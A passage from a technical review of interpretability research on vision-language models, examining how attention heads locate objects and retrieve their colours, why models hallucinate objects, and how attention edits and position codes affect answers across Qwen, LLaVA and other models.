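If the model encodes an object's colour but doesn't use it, directing more attention to the object might correct the answer. Veikherman and colleagues added 2 to the attention scores of the object's tokens, in every head and layer and for every question token. This multiplies the object's attention by about 7.4 before rescaling, a much gentler change than forcing heads to attend to one region.

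The edit corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors in which the researchers had detected the evidence, compared with 12 per cent of the other errors. In one example, it changed the answer from "wood" to "glass". The edit also made 4.74 per cent of the correct answers wrong. The researchers chose the edit's strength to keep that figure below 5 per cent.

The difference between the two groups supports dividing the errors into utilisation and representation failures. However, about three quarters of the errors with detectable evidence remained after the edit added attention at the object's correct location. In those cases, the added attention may have been too weak, or the problem may lie in what the heads copy or how later layers use it.

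The corrections don't identify the original cause either. More attention to the object would help a head that had been attending elsewhere, but it would also amplify a colour that the head was already copying too weakly. Recording the feature retrieval heads' attention before the edit would distinguish the two cases.

### Attending to the right place and answering wrongly

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* examined attention in 100 of LLaVA-1.5's failures on questions about whether an object was present. In about 15 per cent of them, attention was concentrated in a single compact area on the relevant object. For example, the model attended to a chair but answered "No" when asked whether there was one.

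The study attributes these failures to later layers mistranslating a feature that attention had retrieved correctly. That is possible, but the heads could also have attended to the chair without copying anything that identified it. In the other 85 per cent of failures, attention was less precisely placed, so many of those could be errors of location.

Conversely, in about 22 per cent of correct answers, attention was scattered across the image, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. Both cases help explain why the study found almost no correlation between the pattern of attention and correctness. Scattered attention is less likely to produce a correct answer about the colour of one small object, so the correlation could be stronger for questions about attributes.

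Prior knowledge can compete with visual information. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pictures altered to contradict familiar facts, including three-legged animals and modified flags and car logos. The model often attended to the right details when counting the altered parts but still answered incorrectly. The vision encoder's output contained the information needed for the count, so the study concludes that memorised knowledge influenced the answer.

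That conclusion fits an error in which later layers don't use the information the heads retrieved. But the attention maps come only from the last layer, where attention may have little to do with that retrieval. Counting also requires the model to combine information from several parts of the image, so the right details may have reached the final token and still been miscounted.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports the same mismatch more generally. Attention in deep layers concentrated on the image regions that contained the evidence, but the models often failed to use it. Highlighting those regions while the model ran improved accuracy on several benchmarks without further training. The models' attention had therefore located useful evidence in at least some of the cases they originally got wrong.

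### Attention to objects that are not in the image

A model can also name an object that isn't there, which researchers call an object hallucination. Many methods for reducing hallucinations assume that the model has paid too little attention to the image. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They asked it to describe 500 photographs from COCO, then compared its attention when it named real objects with its attention when it named hallucinated ones.

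The model's attention to the image was highest in layers 20 to 27. In these layers, the two groups of words had similar average image attention, and in the examples shown, both groups drew attention to specific regions. A strong, focused attention map is therefore poor evidence that an object exists. Visual attention sinks, which receive attention whatever the model is writing, may partly explain the similar averages.

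Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to decode the image patches that received the most attention. When the model correctly named a suitcase, these patches decoded to fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it hallucinated a mobile phone, the patches showed a blurry area on the ground and did not decode to a word for a phone.

They turned this difference into a detector that compares each object word with the words decoded from its three most attended patches. Of the words it flagged, 79 per cent were hallucinations, and it found 80 per cent of all hallucinations. For an earlier method that uses only the amount of attention in layers 5 to 18, the corresponding figures were 65 and 72 per cent. The amount of attention in earlier layers may thus carry some information about correctness, even if it doesn't in layers 20 to 27.

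Wang and colleagues tested whether the attended region caused the hallucination by covering it and having the model describe the image again. In about two thirds of cases, the hallucinated object disappeared from the description. They conclude that the model had misread an ambiguous area, for example by taking a round, ceramic-looking patch for a bowl. In the remaining third, the model named the same object again but attended to a different region. This region often decoded to an object that was in the image, but the model still wrote the word that the context suggested, such as "microwave" in a kitchen.

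These cases resemble those in which the model reads the image poorly and those in which it ignores what it has read. The proportions are rough because covering part of a photograph can change the whole description, and an object may go unmentioned only because the new description covers other things. Covering random regions of the same size would show how often that happens.

Wrong attributes need a different comparison from hallucinated objects, which have no correct patches for the model to attend to. If the model calls the red square blue, the square is still in the image, and the blue circle may be too. The model could then give the image the same total attention for a right and a wrong answer but divide it differently between the square and the circle. Wang and colleagues also report attention by layer rather than by head, so a small group of heads could behave differently without changing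 the layer's average much.

Their detector could miss such an error. If the heads had attended to the blue circle, its patches would decode to "blue", which matches the word the model wrote. To catch the mistake, the detector would also have to check whether the attended patches belonged to the square.

### Heads that promote hallucinated objects

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, looked for the heads that contribute to hallucinations. They erased one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured how much the probability of a hallucinated word fell. They then compared the 20 heads with the largest effect, the 20 with the smallest, and the average over all heads:

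| Heads | Total attention to text divided by total attention to the image |
|---|---|
| 20 with the largest effect on hallucinated words | 5.1 |
| Average over all heads | 2.4 |
| 20 with the smallest effect | 1.5 |

The heads with the largest effect are in the middle and upper layers, mostly the middle ones. Their attention maps also resemble those of Vicuna-7B, the language model from which LLaVA was built, with a cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the heads with the smallest effect. Sun and colleagues suggest that the heads' bias toward text comes from the language model.

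They tested this by changing the 20 heads' attention while the model wrote. Whenever a head attended too much to text, they multiplied its text weights by 0.1 and its image weights by 3.5. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 51.8 to 32.1 per cent, and the model's score on MM-Vet, a general test of visual ability, rose from 27.6 to 30.5. The higher score makes it unlikely that the edit reduced hallucinations only by damaging the model's ability to describe images.

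Reliance on text could produce wrong colours in the same way. Heads that attend to the image might raise the score for "red" while heads that attend to the text raise the score for "yellow", and the model would name whichever colour scored higher. The answer could then be wrong even if the feature retrieval heads attended to the right object and copied its colour correctly.

The erasure experiment doesn't show that this happens with colours, or that the 20 heads specifically promote errors. Erasing a head that supports object words in general would also lower the probability of hallucinated ones. Comparing the effect of erasure on real and hallucinated objects would show whether the 20 heads promote errors specifically or object words in general. For colours, researchers could erase the same heads while the model answers questions it normally gets wrong, and measure whether the correct colour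 becomes more probable relative to the one the model had named.

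## Other models, photographs and kinds of attribute

Most of the detailed evidence about these heads comes from the Qwen models. The published results for LLaVA-1.5 seem to conflict. Assouel and colleagues found all three of their head types in that model, and changed the colour it named by editing position codes. Gandikota and Bau conclude that the LLaVA models and Bunny, a small VLM, have no comparable set of gaze heads. The two studies used different images, edits and ways of choosing heads, so both results could be correct.

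### Swapping the positions of two animals

Assouel and colleagues made 200 photorealistic images with a graphics engine. Each shows two animals of different colours, such as a red dolphin and a green camel, on a beach, in a salt desert or in a museum. The animals' positions vary, but one is always clearly to the left of the other. The prompt describes one animal and stops before the second, as in "There is a red dolphin and a".

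Suppose the red dolphin is on the left and the green camel is on the right, so the model should say "green". To make it select the dolphin instead, the researchers estimate the two position IDs by averaging a head's output over many runs with each ID. They then subtract the ID for the right and add the ID for the left:

o′ = o + α(d_left − d_right)

Here o is the head's original output, d_left and d_right are the averages, and α sets the strength of the edit. If the head uses position IDs, the model should now output "red".

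The researchers edited the outputs of the ID retrieval heads, which find the described animal, and of the ID selection heads, which select the target's position. For the feature retrieval heads, they made the same change to the queries, because these heads should use the position ID to locate the target in the image.

The edit succeeded in more than 79 per cent of cases for every head type in all seven models, including both sizes of LLaVA-1.5. But the researchers tried many strengths and between 2 and 200 heads, then reported the best combination for each model and head type. These success rates are therefore for a tuned edit, and an untuned one could do much worse.

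The expected wrong answer, "red", is also in the prompt. A model damaged by a strong edit might repeat it, which would count as a success. Adding random vectors of the same size would show how often that happens. The key swap in the colour question avoids this problem because its prompt contains no colour words. It was also highly effective in both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, so it is the better evidence that LLaVA-1.5 uses an object's position to find its colour.

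### Redirecting attention in ten models

Gandikota and Bau repeated their comic-strip experiment in other models, forcing the heads with the highest gaze scores onto one of six panels. Guessing would again succeed 16.7 per cent of the time. For each model they tried several numbers of heads and reported the best result:

| Model | Heads redirected | Gaze heads | Other heads | Difference in points |
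|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 10 | 68.6% | 1.3% | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75 | 72.9% | 1.5% | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1% | 14.6% | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 500 | 70.2% | 12.0% | 58.2 |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7% | 13.0% | 55.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 66.2% | 0.0% | 66.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7% | 31.0% | 31.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0% | 13.8% | 25.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 100 | 35.3% | 26.7% | 8.6 |
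| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3% | 0.0% | 8.3 |

In Qwen3-VL, the number of heads needed for the best result rises with model size, from about 2 per cent of all heads in the 2B model to 12 per cent in the 32B model.

The models don't divide cleanly into those with gaze heads and those without. LLaVA-1.5-13B scores far below InternVL3.5-8B, but the advantage of its gaze heads over other heads is only about 6 points smaller. InternVL's gaze heads also have no advantage in small groups. Redirecting 50 of them succeeded in 36.0 per cent of cases, compared with 40.7 per cent for 50 other heads from the same layers. The evidence that the mechanism is missing is much stronger for LLaVA-NeXT and Bunny than for LLaVA-1.5.

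### Why the results for LLaVA differ

The animal images have two possible positions, while the comic strips have six. A rough position code could distinguish left from right but be too imprecise to pick out the fourth of six panels. This would fit other results from Assouel and colleagues, who suggest that LLaVA-1.5-7B has less precise position codes than the models that did better on their caption task.

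The comic strips also fit LLaVA's image input poorly. A strip is 1,536 pixels wide and 256 high, but LLaVA-1.5 takes a square image of 336 by 336 pixels. Its standard processing enlarges the strip and crops it to the middle, which leaves about one panel. Gandikota and Bau instead squeezed the whole strip into the square, making each panel 56 pixels wide and 336 high. With 100 heads redirected, accuracy rose from 17.8 to 24.7 per cent.

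Panels this narrow may still be hard to describe. Ovis and InternVL also received squeezed strips and did much better, so the distortion can't be the whole explanation, but it may affect LLaVA more. Asking each model an ordinary question about one panel, without any edit, would show whether it can read the squeezed strip.

The two studies also use different criteria to select heads, one their effect on a colour word and the other their attention to the image. If LLaVA first copies the panel's contents to the words of the question, the heads that supply the answer at the final token could be attending to text rather than the image, and the gaze score would miss them.

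Finally, a head can still read text after a change to the position code, but it can hardly do so when its attention is forced onto a panel. Losing that text could disrupt LLaVA more than Qwen.

Other evidence suggests that attention in LLaVA can follow a described object. Kang, Kim and colleagues identified localization heads, and their published code is written for LLaVA. Veikherman and colleagues located objects almost perfectly from attention in LLaVA-1.6-7B, also called LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Neither result shows that the heads retrieve the object's colour, but both make it likely that LLaVA has heads that can find an object.

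LLaVA-1.5 therefore probably does use position to retrieve colours, although Gandikota and Bau failed to find a small set of heads that reliably makes it describe any chosen panel. Repeating their test with two panels instead of six would show how much of the disagreement comes from the number of positions.

### The frozen-encoder explanation

Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads may form only when developers train the vision encoder together with the language model. Many VLMs start with an encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP, which has already learned to match whole images with captions. Developers can keep training this encoder as part of the VLM or freeze it, leaving its weights unchanged.

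Gandikota and Bau report that the developers of Qwen2-VL, Ovis and InternVL3.5 trained their encoders, while those of the two LLaVA models and Bunny kept theirs frozen. The first three models had redirection scores above 60 per cent, and the other three scored below 40. They reason that a frozen encoder might represent the image as a whole but leave the individual patches too similar for a few heads to pick out one panel.

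Their best evidence is a comparison of Bunny with Ovis. Both use the same type of SigLIP encoder, but Bunny's is frozen. Redirection reached 8.3 per cent in Bunny and 68.7 per cent in Ovis. Bunny's small size is unlikely to be the reason for its low rate, since the even smaller InternVL3.5-2B reached 64.0 per cent. The encoder's original training on captions can't be the reason either, because Ovis started with an encoder trained in the same way.

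But Bunny and Ovis also use different language models and pass image information to them in different ways. LLaVA-1.5 also differs from the Qwen models in image resolution. Any of these differences could affect redirection. Gandikota and Bau present the explanation only as a hypothesis, and propose testing it by freezing or training the same encoder while keeping the language model fixed.

The results for LLaVA-1.5 already rule out a strong version of the explanation. If LLaVA-1.5 has a frozen encoder and still uses position codes to retrieve colours, a frozen encoder does not prevent feature retrieval heads from forming. It might make the position codes less precise or spread retrieval over more heads. Researchers could try the key swap on Bunny to find out whether this also applies to that model.

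### Photographs of everyday scenes

Gandikota and Bau tested redirection on COCO photographs using Qwen3-VL-8B and the same 100 heads they had found with comic strips. They forced the heads to attend to the box around one labelled object and asked, "What is the main object in this part of the image?" Claude Sonnet then judged whether the answer named that object. The test covered 23,452 objects:

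| Size of the object | Gaze heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 80.3% | 36.6% |
| Medium | 76.2% | 19.4% |
| Small | 61.7% | 18.6% |
| All | 76.5% | 25.9% |

The other heads succeed fairly often with large objects, probably because these are often the photograph's main subject, which the model would name anyway. The gap between the columns is therefore more informative than the gaze heads' score alone.

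The result for small objects applies only to the largest of them, because Gandikota and Bau left out objects whose boxes covered fewer than 750 pixels, which removed about four fifths of the small ones. A box that small covers only a few image tokens, so the heads have little to attend to. The same limit would make it hard to test the colour of a distant traffic light.

The researchers also told Claude Sonnet which object they had targeted, which may have made its scoring too generous. This should affect both columns, so it is unlikely to explain the 50-point difference between the overall scores. The experiment shows that heads found with comics can select an object in a photograph, but it doesn't test whether they can retrieve its colour or shape, because the answers are all names of objects.

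Assouel and colleagues ran a different test on COCO photographs, with both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. They had each model list the objects in an image, and averaged the output of the ID selection heads just before the model named the first object. They then inserted this average into a run on another photograph, just before the model named its second object. If the heads supply a position ID, the model should name the first object again instead of the second.

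The edit had some success, but the study reports the results only as a bar chart whose axis ends at 0.8. The first object a model names can be almost anywhere in a photograph, so averaging over many images should blur any code for an exact place. The average may represent something closer to "first in the list" than to "upper left". This would be consistent with the evidence that position IDs in the Qwen models depend on the arrangement of the objects. If so, the edit could work by making the model repeat its first answer, without giving it a location in the image.

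### Whether colour, shape and text share heads

Gandikota and colleagues write that the earlier study of gaze heads, by Gandikota and Bau, showed individual heads specialising in different types of content, such as colour, objects and mood. However, the experiments in that study redirect heads in groups, the smallest of which had five heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, and don't measure what each head retrieves. Colour may well have its own heads, but these experiments don't establish that.

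The later study by Gandikota and colleagues gives better evidence of specialisation, because separate searches with letters, plain shapes and small drawings found partly different heads. The letter and shape searches shared 14 of their top 32 heads, whereas two random sets would share about one.

The heads that find the right region seem to be more general, since the same binding heads work whether the question names a shape or a colour. The model may use the same heads to locate an object for many kinds of question, and partly different heads to retrieve its attributes. But finding the red circle to read its letter doesn't require the same heads as finding the circle to say that it is red.

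*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) examines more directly how individual heads specialise in semantic or visual attributes. It decodes their activations with the model's final layer, as the logit lens does. This method can identify a head that writes colour words, but cannot show whether the colour came from the image or the prompt.

Some heads may matter for several kinds of visual question. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* looks for heads that attend to the object described by a phrase such as "the man in the red shirt". It scores each head by its total attention to the correct region from the tokens at which the model predicts its output. Across four VLMs and five benchmarks, masking the 20 highest-scoring heads reduced accuracy at locating the object by up to 80 percentage points, while masking 20 random heads had little effect. The high-scoring heads also had a causal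 effect in tasks about attributes, spatial relations and counting.

This is some of the strongest evidence that a model can depend on a small set of heads that attend to the right object. In Qwen3-VL-8B's letter task, by contrast, blocking attention from the colon to the image in even 256 heads had little effect, perhaps because information about the letter had already reached other tokens. However, masking can't show whether the model lost the object's location or its colour.

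To find out whether the same heads retrieve colour and shape, researchers could ask about both attributes using the same images. They could select the heads that transfer colour when patched, test whether patching those heads also transfers shape, and then repeat the test starting with shape. Each group of heads would transfer both attributes if the heads were shared, but only the attribute used to select it if they were separate.

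### A second spatial signal

Cui and colleagues find that the position code directing these heads comes mainly from the vision encoder, which spreads information about the objects' order into the background. The language backbone adds a weaker signal at the objects' tokens.

They isolated the backbone's signal in Qwen2-VL-7B by removing the encoder's order information, as in their experiment with three coloured squares. They then replaced only the squares' tokens with tokens from a run with a different order. At some layers from 11 to 20, this made the model name the colour of the wrong square. Since the encoder no longer supplied the order, the backbone must have computed it.

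This helps explain an apparent conflict between the findings of Cui and colleagues and those of Assouel and colleagues. Cui and colleagues replaced only the objects' tokens, leaving the encoder's signal in place, and this did not reliably change the answer. Yet Assouel and colleagues could redirect the model by swapping only the keys at the objects' patches, which suggests that those patches carry the code.

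A likely reason is that the edits cover different numbers of layers. Cui and colleagues changed the tokens at one layer, so later layers could restore the original order from the background. Assouel and colleagues changed the keys throughout the layers where the feature retrieval heads work, so the model cannot correct them before those heads use them. The questions also differ. Cui and colleagues ask for the square to the left or right of another, so the model must work out a spatial relation before retrieving the colour. If the explanation about layers is right, the heads find an object by a code at its own patches, but the model can rebuild that code from elsewhere in the image.

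Cui and colleagues also tested the encoder's signal on COCO photographs. The model had to say whether one object was to the left or right of another, or above or below it. They took the directions that their classifiers used to recognise an object's position and added them to the image tokens:

e′ = e + αᵢpᵢ

Here e is the vector of an image token, pᵢ is the direction for position i, and αᵢ sets the strength, from 1 to 15. They compared this with adding random directions:

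| Model and edit | Accuracy | Earlier errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, no edit | 53% | |
| Gemma-3-4B, random directions | 57% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, position directions | 72% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, no edit | 60% | |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, random directions | 65% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, position directions | 82% | 54.5% |

For these results, they chose the strength of the edit separately for each image, which gave the edit several chances to produce the right answer. The gains persisted when they chose the strength on one set of images and tested it on another, so choosing it for each image can't explain the whole improvement.

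How the edit works is less clear. It applies to every image token, including those outside any object, so it adds no information about which object is on the left. Cui and colleagues argue that it amplifies the order information already present. They also found that directions learned from horizontal arrangements corrected 33 per cent of errors about vertical ones, almost as many as directions learned from vertical arrangements (35 per cent). They take this as evidence of a shared code for order, but it might also mean that the edit helps with spatial questions in some more general way.

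These answers are spatial relations, so the experiment doesn't show that a stronger signal from the encoder would help a model name colours. It does suggest that when a model names the wrong object's colour, the feature retrieval heads might be working normally but receiving a poor position code because the encoder represented the layout badly.

### The models tested so far

The four main studies cover these models:

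| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Assouel and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B; Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 7B and 32B; LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B; LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
| Gandikota and Bau | Qwen3-VL-2B, 4B, 8B and 32B; Qwen2-VL-7B; Ovis1.5-8B; InternVL3.5-2B and 8B; LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B; LLaVA-NeXT-7B; Bunny-3B |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B and 7B; Qwen3-VL-8B; Gemma-3-4B; Pixtral-12B |
| Gandikota and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3-VL-8B, with further tests on other sizes and families |

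Assouel and colleagues also analysed the activations of Idefics2-8B and found that it represents relative position much as the Qwen models do. Gandikota and colleagues report binding, relay and gaze heads at every size of Qwen3-VL from 2B to 32B.

The coverage is less even than it looks in the table. Qwen models appear in all four studies, and most of the experiments that separate queries, keys and values use Qwen3-VL-8B. The largest models tested have 32 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether much larger VLMs use the same heads.

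All these methods require reading a model's internal activations, and most require changing them while the model runs. Outside researchers can do this with models whose weights are public, but not with models they can reach only through an interface that accepts images and returns text. They could still test whether such a model makes more errors when objects share colours and shapes, but they couldn't tell which heads, if any, caused the errors.
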